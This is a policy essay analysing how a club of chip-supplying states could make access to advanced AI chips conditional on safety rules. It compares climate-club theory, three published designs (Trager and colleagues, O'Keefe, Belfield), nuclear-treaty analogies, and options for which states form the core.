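Hovi and colleagues simulate how a club might grow from a handful of founders. The incentive to join is a members-only trade agreement, which becomes more valuable as the club's market grows. The countries that need the least persuasion join first, and their markets then help attract the next ones. The United States or the European Union could under some conditions start such a club alone, but China could not. The founders also have to let in any country that meets the terms.

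### A joining condition for chips

In Nordhaus's example, the United States weighs $52.3 billion in trade effects against $8.2 billion in net climate costs. An importing state faces a similar choice over chips, which depends on three quantities:

- *V* is the value to the state of full access to advanced AI chips, after paying for them.
- *s* is the share of that value it could get outside the club.
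- *C* is the cost of adopting the club's rules and enforcing them.

A member gets *V* − *C*, and a state that stays out gets *sV*. The state therefore joins if

*(1 − s)V > C*

Suppose *V* is $10 billion a year and *C* is $2 billion. If the state can get 30 percent of the value elsewhere, staying out costs it $7 billion a year and complying costs $2 billion, so it joins. If it can get 85 percent elsewhere, staying out costs $1.5 billion, so it does not join. It breaks even at 80 percent (*s* = 0.8). These figures are illustrative, and a real government would find *V* especially hard to estimate.

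*s* depends on more than the market share of Chinese chips, because a state outside the club could also rent compute abroad, smuggle chips in or run models that others have published. If its government mainly wants chatbots for schools and ministries, these substitutes may give it most of what it needs. A government that wants to train its own large models, or to keep sensitive data within its borders, would have a much lower *s*. The club can reduce *s* by controlling rented compute too, but it can't do much about models that anyone can download.

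A state's loss from refusing also depends on how many others refuse. Suppose outside sellers have enough capacity to give one refusing state 85 percent of *V*. If two equal states refuse and split that capacity, and the value of compute is proportional to its quantity, each gets about 43 percent. Each then loses about 5.7 by staying out, so each would do better to join. In the short run, a small outside supply therefore limits how many states would do better to refuse. But over several years, purchases by the refusing states could pay for new chip plants, and *s* would rise for everyone.

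A stricter standard can also backfire, as the $100 carbon price did. Take three states that each put *V* at 10, with *s* at 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7. They lose 8, 5 and 3 by staying out. All three accept rules that cost 2, two accept rules that cost 4, and only one accepts rules that cost 6. Whether the club should accept losing members depends on how much safety the stricter rules add and which states drop out.

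The condition leaves out any effect that a state's own decision to join has on the global risk from AI. That effect is close to zero for a small country with no company able to train a leading model, but not for China, whose rules would affect everyone's safety, including its own. If joining makes a state safer by an amount *R*, then *R* should be added to the left-hand side of the condition. In the example with *s* at 0.85, the state would join if *R* were worth more than 0.5.

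The condition also assumes that suppliers will deliver. If a state thinks they will deliver only with probability *p*, and expects to use outside sources if they don't, it joins when *p(1 − s)V* exceeds *C*. Distrust can therefore keep out even a state with few alternatives. For example, a state with *s* at 0.3 would stay out if it put *p* at 0.25, because *p(1 − s)V* would be 1.75, less than the *C* of 2.

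Joining and complying are separate decisions. A member could copy the club's rules into its law but spend nothing on enforcing them. If inspectors catch this with probability *d*, and the member then loses access, complying is the better choice only if *d(1 − s)V* exceeds *C*. With *s* at 0.3, inspectors need to catch at least 29 percent of members that cheat this way. With *s* at 0.7, the state would still rather join than stay out, but inspectors need to catch 67 percent. The club may therefore attract some members that benefit from joining but have little reason to comply.

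### Where chips differ from tariffs

A small tariff can work. In Nordhaus's model, a 2 percent tariff is enough for full membership at a carbon price of $25, and governments could raise it a little if it proved too weak. Denying chips is closer to all-or-nothing. For most buyers it is a far heavier penalty, which helps a club with demanding requirements. But few governments would leave a friendly state's data centres empty over a late inspection report, and members would know that. The club could soften the penalty with quotas, slower deliveries or a limit to older chips, but it would then have less leverage. With *s* at 0.6, withholding half the lost value only just matches a compliance cost of 2.

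A supplier state that denies chips gives up sales. Nordhaus sees such losses to the sanctioning country as a defect of most sanctions and a large part of the case for using tariffs instead. In his model, a small tariff leaves the country that charges it better off, because foreign sellers absorb part of the cost. He contrasts this with European sanctions on Russian energy firms, which are likely to raise prices for European consumers. Chip denial resembles the energy sanctions more than the tariff. When chips are scarce, a supplier can sell the refused chips to another buyer and lose very little. In a glut it loses more, so each supplier is tempted to leave the refusing to others.

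Barrett raises a similar doubt about clubs that share technology. Several agreements, including the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer, require members to cooperate on research but do not encourage them to keep the results from outsiders. Barrett thinks this is probably because withholding the results would hurt the members themselves. Hovi and colleagues reply that states sometimes accept losses for a purpose they consider important enough, and cite American and European sanctions against Russia. Their reply fits the existing chip controls on China, which rest on military fears. It is less clear that a government would give up sales to a harmless country because that country had not passed an AI law.

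The club could instead charge non-members more for chips. The surcharge could start small and rise gradually, and suppliers would earn money from it as long as buyers had few alternatives. This would be much closer to Nordhaus's tariff. But a rich state could pay the surcharge and train dangerous models without any safety rules. A climate club can tolerate a few states that keep emitting, because the harm they do is limited, but a club meant to prevent a catastrophe might not be able to tolerate even a few holdouts.

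This difference comes from how each kind of harm builds up. In Nordhaus's model, every ton of carbon dioxide does the same damage, so a club whose members produce most of the world's emissions delivers most of the benefit. He did not model damage that becomes catastrophic beyond some threshold, and says it would raise different problems. Some AI risks may be of that kind. If one developer in one state could cause the disaster, a club with 90 percent of the world's compute might prevent much less than 90 percent of the danger.

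AI capability is also partly a positional good, meaning that its value depends on having more of it than others. An army or a software company gains less from a new model if its rivals have one too. Hovi and colleagues note that preferential access to a new technology would probably lose value as more countries shared it, whereas access to a common market gains value. This weakens the snowball effect in their simulations. Late joiners may still be just as motivated, since a state that stays out after its rivals have all joined will fall behind them. The larger problem is that existing members have a reason to keep out even newcomers that would comply, while in a climate club every newcomer that cuts emissions makes the others better off.

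Compliance is much easier to measure for a climate club than for an AI club. A carbon price is a single number that outsiders can look up, although a government can blunt its effect with fuel subsidies. Nordhaus prefers prices to emission quotas partly because countries can negotiate one price more easily than a separate quota for each country. Hovi and colleagues think a common price is politically unrealistic and instead have members spend a fixed share of their output on cutting emissions, which is also a single number. An AI standard has to cover the tests that developers run, the security of model weights and the government's willingness to punish a national champion. Inspectors can check that a law exists, but judging whether a test would have caught a dangerous model will be much harder.

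Chips have one advantage over tariffs. A tariff hurts an outsider in proportion to the size of the club's market, so a small new club poses only a weak threat. That is one reason Nordhaus's club does so badly at $100. A chip club could have its full leverage before any importing state joined, if its founders included the suppliers that no buyer can replace and they held together.

### What real climate clubs have done

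Nobody has yet tried Nordhaus's design. In *Climate club politics*, a 2026 review of 136 publications, Unger finds no existing climate club that combines binding rules with sanctions, and none that charges a tariff on non-members. Most of the literature discusses hypothetical clubs. The real ones mostly share knowledge, help governments design policies and draw attention to neglected subjects. Hovi and colleagues report that Weischer, Morgan and Patel reached a similar view in 2012, after examining seventeen clubs that were little more than forums for political dialogue.

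The best-known example is the Climate Club, which the G7 and the German government started in 2022 to work on cutting industrial emissions. It began with only the G7 countries, but Germany then sought members in the Global South to make it more representative, and it now has 46. Nordhaus's model depends on penalising countries that stay out, which the Climate Club does not do. Its growth is therefore no evidence that countries would accept burdensome obligations to avoid a penalty.

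Other clubs have grown by requiring little of the countries that join. Unger cites a study by Koppenborg of the Powering Past Coal Alliance, whose members promise to stop burning coal for electricity. Most members either had no coal power when they joined or were already close to ending it, so *C* in the joining condition was close to zero. A chip club could easily grow in the same way, because a state with no company that trains frontier models would give up almost nothing by adopting strict rules for such companies, and would be glad to have the chips. *C* is highest for the states with the most to regulate, and China, which has its own chip industry, also has better alternatives than most.

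Even countries that make a specific promise may not act on it. Unger reports that 160 countries agreed under the Global Methane Pledge to collectively cut methane emissions by 30 percent by 2030. Four years after the pledge began, only a few had drawn up concrete plans, and fewer still could show verifiable reductions. She also finds that the problem clubs were meant to solve returns as they grow. Members of the Climate and Clean Air Coalition said that it became harder to agree on common objectives as more countries joined.

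Some researchers see value in weak clubs. *The strength of weakness pseudo clubs in the climate regime* (2020) argues that "pseudo-clubs", groups with blurred membership and few benefits exclusive to members, can still prepare the ground for emission cuts by solving technical and coordination problems in measuring greenhouse gases. Unger likewise credits some clubs with progress in narrow fields that the UN talks handle badly. The argument also applies to AI, because a chip club could hardly certify anyone until states agreed on how to test models. But a group that only develops tests would not need to control chips.

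The European Union's carbon border charge comes closer to a real penalty. Importers of goods such as steel and cement pay for the carbon emitted in making them, and they pay less if the exporting country already has a carbon price. This gives foreign governments a reason to adopt a carbon price, if only to collect the money themselves. Szulecki, Overland and Smith argued in 2022 that the charge works as a de facto climate club. Unger disagrees, arguing that the EU isn't a climate club and that the charge is part of its domestic law. She has the better case on the definition, since other countries don't join anything or help write the rules. The charge still shows that one large market can attach conditions to trade without first forming a club, as American export law already does with chips. Nordhaus, though, expected this kind of duty to have little effect on participation.

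The Minerals Security Partnership resembles a chip-supplier club more closely in its membership and subject. The United States and thirteen partners formed it in 2022 to diversify the supply of critical minerals, many of which go into batteries and other clean technology. It also promotes higher environmental and social standards in mining, so it can be read as a small climate club. It would be an odd one, because its main benefit is a more secure supply and a country's strategic alignment counts for more than its environmental record. Its defenders can reply that investment from the partnership gives mining countries a reason to raise their standards, but that is a much weaker incentive than losing access to something they need. In November 2025, China launched its own group of 19 countries for cooperation on green mining and minerals, which gives mining countries another partner to turn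 to.

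## Tying chip access to safety rules: three detailed designs

An importing state cannot judge whether access to chips is worth accepting the rules until somebody has specified what the rules are, who decides whether a state has kept them and what happens if it hasn't. Three proposals cover these points in some detail, though each leaves gaps. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes that an international organisation certify governments, much as a UN agency already audits countries' aviation safety. O'Keefe's Chips for Peace combines regulation with a share in the benefits of AI. Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement adapts an export rule from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT).

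| | Trager and colleagues | O'Keefe | Belfield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Licensing laws and the capacity to enforce them | Rules against catastrophic risks, not yet written | Safeguards for the largest training runs |
| Who judges | A new International AI Organization | The club's experts and other members | A new International AI Agency |
| What members withhold | Their markets for AI products, and optionally chips | Chips, and possibly cloud computing and risky models | The most advanced chips and the equipment to make them |
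| Above what quantity | No figure for exports | No figure | "Large quantities", undefined |
| How a state loses access | It fails certification | Members expel it | It fails to comply, or fails to take part |
| How it regains access | It earns the certificate, with technical help | No procedure | Suppliers reassess once it complies |

### A certificate for governments

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) audits how well each state oversees its airlines and publishes the results, but it cannot ground a plane. National governments enforce the standards. If the US Federal Aviation Administration finds that a country's oversight falls short of ICAO standards, it can bar that country's airlines from the United States. China and the European Union have related rules, so a country that wants to fly to the largest markets has to meet at least some of the standards.

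Trager and colleagues would divide the work on AI in the same way. Their International AI Organization (IAIO) would examine governments instead of companies, checking whether each state has put the agreed standards into law and can reliably enforce them. The enforcement check comes from the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), the intergovernmental body against money laundering, which assesses both whether a country has the right laws and whether its system achieves 11 defined outcomes.

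Their sample standard has three kinds of licence. A developer would need the first to build or release a model above a compute threshold, for example 10²⁴ FLOP. Companies that train such models would need the second, which they would get by showing good security and a clean record. The third would cover data centres with more than, say, 1,000 data-centre chips. Their operators would have to account for every such chip they bought and refuse to serve unlicensed developers. These thresholds determine which companies a government must license, not how many chips the country may import.

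As the main penalty, certified states would refuse to import goods whose supply chains use AI from uncertified states. They could also refuse to export chips to those states. A state would then need a certificate to get chips, but suppliers could still refuse a certified state for other reasons.

The import bar changes the joining condition from the climate-club comparison, in which a state joins if the chips it would otherwise lose, *(1 − s)V*, are worth more than the cost of the rules, *C*. If *M* is what the state would lose in export markets, the condition becomes

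*(1 − s)V + M > C*

Suppose full access to chips is worth 10 to a state, which can get 70 percent of that value elsewhere, and the burden of following the rules is 4. The state would lose only 3 by going without the club's chips, so it would not join a club that withholds nothing else. An import bar that takes away another 2 would raise its loss to 5 and make joining worthwhile. But if the suppliers leave chips out, the loss from the import bar (*M*) has to exceed the burden of the rules (*C*) on its own, and *M* is close to zero for a country that sells few AI products abroad. Customs officers would also struggle to tell whether a car's designers had used an uncertified model. Trager and colleagues acknowledge that software is harder to control than physical goods.

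In a stronger version, a state would have to write the trade restrictions into its own law to get a certificate. Punishment of uncertified states would then be automatic, and governments would have to spend political effort to avoid imposing it. Trager and colleagues concede that the departure of one important market could then set off a cascade of others. The rule would also be hard to enforce against an irreplaceable supplier. If Taiwan lost its certificate for selling to an uncertified state, the other members would have to stop buying the chips on which the scheme depends, so they would be more likely to overlook the sale.

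The record of the existing bodies is encouraging but hard to interpret. Trager and colleagues report that 76 percent of countries complied with the FATF's recommendations in 2022, up from 36 percent in 2012, but they caution that it is hard to measure whether money laundering fell. They also credit ICAO's system with a drop in airline accidents from 41 in 1944 to 23 in 2019, despite a vast increase in passengers, but better aircraft surely explain much of that drop.

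### Safety rules and benefits in one package

In O'Keefe's package, sharing the benefits of AI compensates states for the cost of regulating it, and denying chips to non-members stops them from undercutting the states that regulate. His standard is narrower than a general AI law. Governments would require developers to test frontier models for dangerous capabilities before release. Only models with such capabilities would face rules on whether and how developers could release them. O'Keefe leaves the content of those rules open, partly because researchers do not yet know how to solve all the safety problems.

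Members would judge one another and could expel a state that broke the rules, but O'Keefe does not say how serious the breach must be, who would vote or how an expelled state could return. Members could still let outsiders use high-risk models under jointly agreed conditions.

Benefit-sharing gives the club something else to withhold only if it can stop the benefit later. Suppliers can quickly end a subsidy or close a cloud account, but they cannot easily recover chips or model weights. O'Keefe concedes that a state might leave the agreement and keep what it received. JOLT Digest's *Seizing Global AI Regulation*, a commentary that supports his plan, questions what the United States would gain from sharing its most advanced technology and warns that recipients could use it against America or its allies. A cautious supplier would therefore offer services before hardware, even if recipients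 preferred otherwise.

### An export rule from the nuclear treaty

Belfield separates monitoring from export control. An International AI Agency would set safeguards and monitor compliance, as the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) does for nuclear energy. Parties to the Secure Chips Agreement would restrict exports of large quantities of top-end chips to states that did not comply. He bases this rule on Article III of the NPT, which he describes as restricting exports to states that have not been found compliant with IAEA safeguards.

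The treaty's own condition is narrower. UNODA's *Text of the Treaty* bars parties from supplying nuclear material, or equipment for processing it, to a non-nuclear-weapon state for peaceful purposes unless the material is under safeguards. This condition applies to the material and doesn't require a judgment of the buyer's government. A chip rule that copied it faithfully would allow supply to any data centre that inspectors could monitor, whatever the country's AI laws. Belfield's version is much stricter because it requires the buyer to have an adequate system for regulating all its frontier developers.

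He would build the agreement in four phases. The first three would introduce a chip registry, custody records with audits, and security features on the chips, all of which would help enforce existing export controls. Reports from only six companies (Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta) would be enough to start the registry. Supply would depend on safety rules only in the fourth phase. This order is politically shrewd because it lets supplier states begin before they agree on the final purpose. It is less attractive to importing states, which would accept closer tracking for years before they could earn better access through good regulation.

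Belfield's text is inconsistent about who would get chips in the fourth phase. In the main argument, a state must comply with the agency's safeguards to get them, but his table of phases withholds chips only from states that do not participate in the agency. He also expects the agency to consist of American allies, without China, yet defends the agreement by saying it offers China a way out of the present controls. These two positions are compatible only if the agency would certify non-members.

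"Large quantities" could mean a limit on yearly purchases or on the total a country owns. Under a yearly limit of 10,000 chips, a state that bought 9,000 a year would own 45,000 after five years without breaking the rule. A fixed limit on the number of chips also allows more computing power as chips get faster. Trager and colleagues suggest licensing data centres by total calculations per second, a better measure that an export rule could also use.

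### One lax state under three sets of rules

Suppose Ruritania, an importing state, has copied the international standard into its law word for word. Its AI regulator has five employees and has never visited a data centre. The country's largest AI company, which the government partly owns, recently trained a very large model without giving the required notice, and the regulator did nothing. Ruritania now wants 50,000 advanced chips.

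Under the scheme of Trager and colleagues, Ruritania would probably fail the IAIO's test of enforcement capacity, because five employees are too few. Ruritanian companies would lose sales in certified markets, but chips would still reach the country unless supplier states had adopted the optional export controls. Ruritania could fix the problem fairly quickly, because the IAIO would offer to monitor companies for governments that lack the staff. Ruritania would still have to punish offenders itself.

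Chips for Peace would leave the outcome to politics. An expert review or another member's intelligence service might discover the unreported training run. Members would then have to expel Ruritania or tolerate the violation, because O'Keefe describes no lesser penalty. He worries that governments will be lenient with their own leading companies. They may be just as lenient with a friendly government, particularly if a strict review of Ruritania would invite one of themselves, so Ruritania would probably keep its chips if it were a useful ally.

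Under the Secure Chips Agreement, the result depends on the date and on which passage of Belfield's text applies. Before the fourth phase, Ruritania gets its chips unless existing export controls block them. Afterwards, it still gets them if participating in the agreement is enough. If it has to comply, the unreported run becomes the main danger, because Belfield's agency would monitor companies and computing clusters as well as laws. Suppliers would stop large shipments and could reassess once Ruritania had complied, but they would not have to resume.

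The designs would therefore catch different kinds of failure. A country with a weak regulator but well-behaved companies could satisfy Belfield's agency and fail the IAIO. If a country had a strong regulator that shielded one secret project, it could pass the IAIO's review but fail that of Belfield's agency. Trager and colleagues keep international inspectors away from companies so that they cannot carry technical secrets between countries, but this also makes it easier for a government to hide its decision not to enforce a rule. They suggest that the IAIO might track the location and ownership of chips, which would give it some evidence that did not come from the regulator.

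Importing states may not trust any of these judges. *The Open-Weight Paradox* proposes regional authorities, under bodies such as the African Union, ASEAN or Mercosur, to check compliance, settle disputes and adapt standards to local conditions. Ruritania might accept an adverse finding from its neighbours more readily than one from Washington, though its neighbours might also be less willing to rule against it.

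Trade law gives suppliers a reason to treat similar cases alike. Trager and colleagues argue that world trade rules allow safety restrictions as long as they do not discriminate arbitrarily. A club that punished Ruritania but spared an equally lax ally would find it hard to claim that it met this condition. It could instead rely on the exception for essential security interests, which gives governments more discretion. But if it did so routinely, importing states would have little reason to believe that compliance would protect them.

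### What a state would have to comply with

The compute thresholds in these proposals differ by a factor of 100. Trager and colleagues use 10²⁴ FLOP as an example, while Belfield builds on the figure of about 10²⁶ that several governments had adopted by 2024. GPT-4, at roughly 2×10²⁵, would have needed a licence under Trager and colleagues' threshold but would not have faced extra scrutiny under Belfield's.

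The designs also differ in how the threshold would change over time. Belfield expects it to rise so that it covers only a few frontier systems. Trager and colleagues would adjust it for improvements in algorithms, which would tend to lower it. If the compute needed for a given capability halves every eight months, the rate that CNAS takes from research published in 2024, a model that once took 10²⁶ FLOP would take 10²⁴ about four and a half years later. By then, a rising threshold would exclude models with capabilities that regulators had once considered dangerous. A falling threshold would still cover them, but it would also cover many more developers and give a small country's regulator far more work.

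O'Keefe's tests for dangerous capabilities avoid this problem because they measure the danger more directly. But they require agreement on what to test and what counts as a failure. Some of the best tests may also rely on technical secrets that leading states will not share. Trager and colleagues suggest that the IAIO could consider a standard that a state recommends without explaining why it is necessary, though they admit that such a standard may persuade fewer governments. An importing state could then lose access to chips under a rule whose justification it was not allowed to see.

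### Military AI and chips already delivered

Trager and colleagues' proposal covers only civilian AI. It excludes systems built under direct state authority for sensitive purposes such as defence and intelligence. They argue that arms control is slow and should not delay civilian rules, and they expect civilian standards to influence military practice over time. But the same chips serve both purposes, so Ruritania could move its most dangerous project into the defence ministry and keep its certificate. O'Keefe's proposal has no such exemption, but he concedes that governments may be less willing to regulate their own AI development than that of private companies.

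A chip agreement that copied the NPT's wording would leave out armed forces. The NPT's safeguards apply to material in "peaceful nuclear activities", according to UNODA. That covers most of what matters in non-nuclear-weapon states because they have promised not to make nuclear weapons, but states have made no comparable promise about military AI.

The nuclear treaty also treated its leading powers differently. In 1967, Japan and the non-nuclear members of the European Community opposed a provision that required safeguards only of states without nuclear weapons, according to the Bureau of International Security and Nonproliferation's *Agreement Between The United States of America and The International Atomic Energy Agency*. The United States later signed an agreement to apply IAEA safeguards on its own territory, and the agreement came into force in 1980. Importing states could make the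 same complaint about a chip club whose strongest suppliers exempted their own military systems, and those suppliers might need to accept similar safeguards at home to answer it.

None of the designs has a reliable way to recover chips after a state has lost access. A government could follow the rules until a large order arrived and then become lax about them. Belfield answers that chips are hard to stockpile because each generation is out of date within years or even months. Obsolescence would keep a state from competing with the leaders, but the state might still reach a dangerous level of capability a few years after them, as the example of the frozen stock showed.

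Suppliers could build conditions into the chips themselves. Belfield describes chips that would slow down or stop without a regular signed approval from another party, but he proposes this mainly as a defence against smuggling. Using it against a lawful buyer whose regulator had become lax would give suppliers much more power, and many governments might refuse to buy chips that a foreign state could switch off. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) proposes a milder use, in which chips outside member states could prove that their owners were keeping to agreed limits on malicious use. Trager and colleagues' import bar needs no special hardware. It would make delivered chips less valuable by closing export markets to what the chips produce, but it would not affect a government that used them only at home.

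### Chips and enriched uranium

Both O'Keefe and Belfield compare advanced chips with uranium. In Belfield's version, training a model corresponds to enriching the uranium. Both processes need a scarce input and a large industrial site that outsiders can detect and monitor. Nuclear explosions and large language models both require finite physical inputs (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2024). If a few states control those inputs, they have some control over who can make the product.

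A chip is arguably more like a centrifuge, which enriches uranium, than like uranium, because uranium becomes part of the bomb while a chip can be reused to train the next model. Anyone who obtains a model's weights can also copy them at almost no cost, which a thief can't do with a bomb. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, a review of 43 works, notes that even Sastry and colleagues, Belfield among them, accept limits to the comparison. Chips are harder to detect than radioactive material, and the release of trained weights has no direct nuclear parallel.

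Horowitz and Kahn (2025) make the most thorough case against the analogy in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*, an essay for AI Frontiers. They argue that AI has far more uses than nuclear technology, that no input to AI is as easy to withhold as enriched uranium or plutonium, and that the strategic value of AI grows gradually.

O'Keefe concedes the point about uses. Because hospitals, banks and schools all want AI, many states have a reason to join a chip club. But for the same reason, cutting off a state does harm well beyond the project that caused the concern, so suppliers will hesitate to do it.

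Horowitz and Kahn question whether withholding chips works. They cite reports of large-scale smuggling into China and predict that Chinese companies can in time replicate what the leading firms do. Belfield replies that the chip supply chain is more concentrated than the nuclear one and took decades and trillions of dollars to build. The evidence up to 2026 favours Belfield on new chips, since the suppliers' market shares have barely fallen. Horowitz and Kahn have the stronger case on models that are already trained. They argue that states will have much less need for controlled chips if freely available models are good enough for most business, criminal and military uses.

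Horowitz and Kahn's argument about degrees explains why all three designs lack a physical threshold for limiting chips. Nuclear inspectors have one because a bomb requires a minimum amount of fissile material, and even a crude bomb transforms a state's position. No particular number of chips separates a harmless country from a dangerous one, so any export limit would be a judgement about risk that governments would have to negotiate and keep revising. Horowitz and Kahn allow that superintelligence might give its creator a lasting advantage like that of nuclear weapons, but they regard the idea as ambiguous and unproven.

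They would rather build on standards bodies such as ICAO, which is also a model for Trager and colleagues. These objections therefore apply mainly to using chip denial as the core penalty, and much less to certifying governments. The critics don't say what would make a reluctant state comply. In aviation, it was the threat of losing access to other countries' markets.

Hatz argues that the nuclear comparison can be useful even where it fails, because past failures also offer lessons. One is the Baruch Plan, the American proposal of 1946 for international control of atomic energy, which the Soviet Union rejected as an attempt to secure American dominance. A chip rule written by the suppliers could look much the same to the states that have to accept it. The nuclear regime also developed slowly. Belfield notes that the IAEA's model agreement on inspections came thirteen years after the agency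 was founded. The need for fissile material did not weaken in that time, but a chip club's customers might have other suppliers by then if it took as long.

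## Who belongs in the core: allies, democracies, or the United States and China together

Writers on the subject have suggested three kinds of core: a coalition of democracies, a group that includes China from the start, or a club founded by allies and open to any state that complies with its rules. China may distrust a chip rule written by American allies, as the Soviet Union distrusted the Baruch Plan. But including China in the core would give it a say over the same chips that supplier states now deny it.

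A workable core must control the chokepoints, include the states that create the risk, and be acceptable to the governments concerned. The table compares the possible founders on the first two criteria, using shares of world AI compute as a rough guide to where the risk arises.

| Core | Main founders | Chokepoints under its control | Share of world AI compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Democracies | United States, Taiwan, South Korea, Japan, Netherlands, other allies | All of them | 80 to 85% |
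| The two leading AI powers | United States, China | Chip design directly, most others only through American law | About 90% |
| Hosts of advanced chip plants | United States, Taiwan, South Korea, probably China | Design, fabrication and memory | At least 90% |

The compute shares are based on estimates by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. An open club founded by allies would start with the same members as the democratic coalition but differ in whom it later admitted.

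### The case for a coalition of democracies

In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei argues that AI will soon be the main source of any country's military and economic power. He compares an army three years behind in AI to medieval swordsmen facing Second World War Marines. He also fears that AI could make repression permanent, because an automated army would obey illegal orders that human soldiers might refuse. If he is right, it matters which governments have the best AI even when every developer passes the same safety tests. An autocracy could follow all the rules on biological weapons and still use its chips to watch its citizens or threaten its neighbours.

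Amodei wants democracies to share chips and chip-making machines freely among themselves and deny them to adversaries. Members would also coordinate their AI safety rules, share the economic benefits and help defend one another against hostile AI. The coalition would start with like-minded democracies and then admit less aligned countries that were prepared to meet its standards. It would attract them by steadily increasing the benefits of joining and the disadvantages of staying out. Ideally, he writes, the whole world would join.

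The coalition's safety rules would build on what Amodei proposes for the United States. Independent testers would examine models above a compute threshold for risks in cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of human control and automated AI research, and the government could block a model that failed. Members would also need safeguards against repression, such as a ban on using fully autonomous weapons at home. Amodei is still urging the United States to adopt most of these measures, so the coalition's most important member would fall short of the entry standard at the start, and the others could hardly exclude it.

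Amodei is chief executive of Anthropic, which competes with Chinese developers and would gain if they had fewer chips. His call for mandatory testing is less self-serving, since the tests would apply to Anthropic's own models. His commercial interest doesn't refute his argument, but it is a reason to look for independent evidence when he credits export controls with much of America's lead in AI. The estimates of Huawei's small output that Feith cited to the Senate give that claim some support, though Feith also campaigns for tighter controls.

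Few other coalitions would have more control over chip supply than a coalition of democracies, because all five main supplier states are democracies, as is Germany. The coalition would also include most of the world's frontier developers, because so many are American, but it would leave out China, which is a major omission.

Allies could probably agree to deny chips to China more easily than to regulate themselves. At the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen in November 2026, President Trump said that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI (The Daily Jagran, *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'*, 2026). A coalition negotiated with the Trump administration might adopt Amodei's export controls but drop his safety rules, so that it would only deny chips to China.

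### Can a coalition check states it excludes?

Ryan (2026), in *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies*, a response to Amodei published by the Toda Peace Institute, objects that the dangers extend beyond the coalition's borders. A pathogen designed with AI, for example, would spread regardless of alliances. Ryan argues that managing such risks requires verification and legitimacy, and that a closed group of states has trouble achieving either. Inspectors need access to wherever the danger is, which may be a country the coalition distrusts, and states expected to obey the rules need a part in writing them. He points out that the NPT and the IAEA, both products of the nuclear age, were built for rivals as well as friends.

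Calling Amodei's coalition "closed" is somewhat unfair, because it is supposed to keep growing. A defender can also reply that inviting a rival into an institution does not give inspectors access to its data centres. Inspectors need the host government's consent, which a government with a secret project will withhold. Denying chips requires no consent and limits what a rival can build even if nobody can see inside its laboratories.

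Ryan notes that in 2001 the United States rejected a draft system for verifying the Biological Weapons Convention and abandoned a decade of negotiations. He concludes that governments should start designing verification for AI early. His example also shows that a universal body can fail because one powerful state walks out, whereas a small coalition could at least begin without everyone's agreement.

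Denying a state chips is a poor substitute for inspecting it, and may become a worse one over time, because suppliers can't record the chips an excluded state makes for itself. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent sees a "paucity of orders" from China for Nvidia's H200, the best chip it may buy under licence, while it builds up its own supply. Bessent thinks China is many years behind, but each Chinese chip that replaces an Nvidia one leaves suppliers with one fewer chip they could have tracked in a registry.

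Ryan makes the stronger argument about legitimacy. Developing countries appear in Amodei's plan only as recipients of benefits, although weak health systems and poorly defended infrastructure leave many of them badly exposed to AI-enabled attacks. Ryan would give the most exposed states a central role in setting standards for testing and reporting. He would also give a body with wider membership than any coalition the power to certify the most dangerous systems and restrict them where necessary. Suppliers would give up little by letting other countries help write the tests, since they would still decide for themselves where to send chips. The certifying body, however, would take part of that decision away from them.

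### A core with China inside

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, the November 2025 draft from researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), addresses a different danger. The researchers expect superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at every mental task, to escape human control no matter who builds it. If they are right, a democratic developer is little safer than a Chinese one, and both have to stop trying to build it.

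They estimate that the nearest Chinese company would catch up about six months into an American pause, and that if both countries stopped but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, the next developer would catch up within a couple of years. They therefore want the United States and China to jointly lead a coalition that would prevent other states from filling the gap. They propose an Executive Council that would begin with these two countries and could later add states with significant power or particular leverage over AI. They want few governments on the council so that it can change the rules quickly.

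The agreement would ban any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. Training GPT-4 took about 20 times the upper limit, and training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about four times. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100 chips, worth roughly $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored site. The United States and China could each gather their own evidence that the other was complying. Parties would restrict exports of chips and manufacturing inputs to states that stayed out. Existing AI systems would remain available for permitted uses.

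This core contains the states that matter most for the risk, but its control of the chokepoints is less secure than its power suggests. Neither member makes EUV machines, and most leading-edge fabrication takes place in Taiwan. The United States could use its export law to reach foreign products, as it does now, but the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan would then have to enforce decisions made by two other governments. Adding the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea to the council would solve that problem for them. Taiwan would be much harder to add, because China claims the island as its territory and would resist any treaty that treated it as a state.

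The physicist Anthony Aguirre has proposed an agreement among all states that host advanced chip manufacturing. Membership would depend on what a country can make, which avoids any judgement of its political system. If China counted as a host, importing states would have almost nowhere outside the group to buy advanced chips. China makes 7-nanometre chips but not the most advanced ones, so whether the club's main rival was a member would depend on the definition of "advanced". Read literally, the criterion also leaves out the Netherlands, which makes the essential chipmaking machines but not the chips. It also makes Taiwan a founder, so an agreement meant to rest on industrial facts would have to confront the dispute over the island's status.

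Two leading powers might keep an agreement more easily than a larger group would, as in the earlier treaty example, since neither would gain much from breaking an AI halt if the other immediately did the same. But a secret breach might give one of them a decisive lead, so inspection is far more important than in a climate treaty, where a country that cheats for a year gains little over its rivals.

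Negotiating such a deal would be harder for Washington than for Beijing. Under a common limit on training, the United States would give up much of its advantage, which the MIRI paper lists among the agreement's costs. The paper also acknowledges that inspections could leak sensitive information, that the agreement creates some risks of authoritarian control, and that the political will for it does not yet exist. China would give up less and, as a party, could buy chips and machines it is now denied. American negotiators would have to believe that superintelligence was a greater danger than Chinese power.

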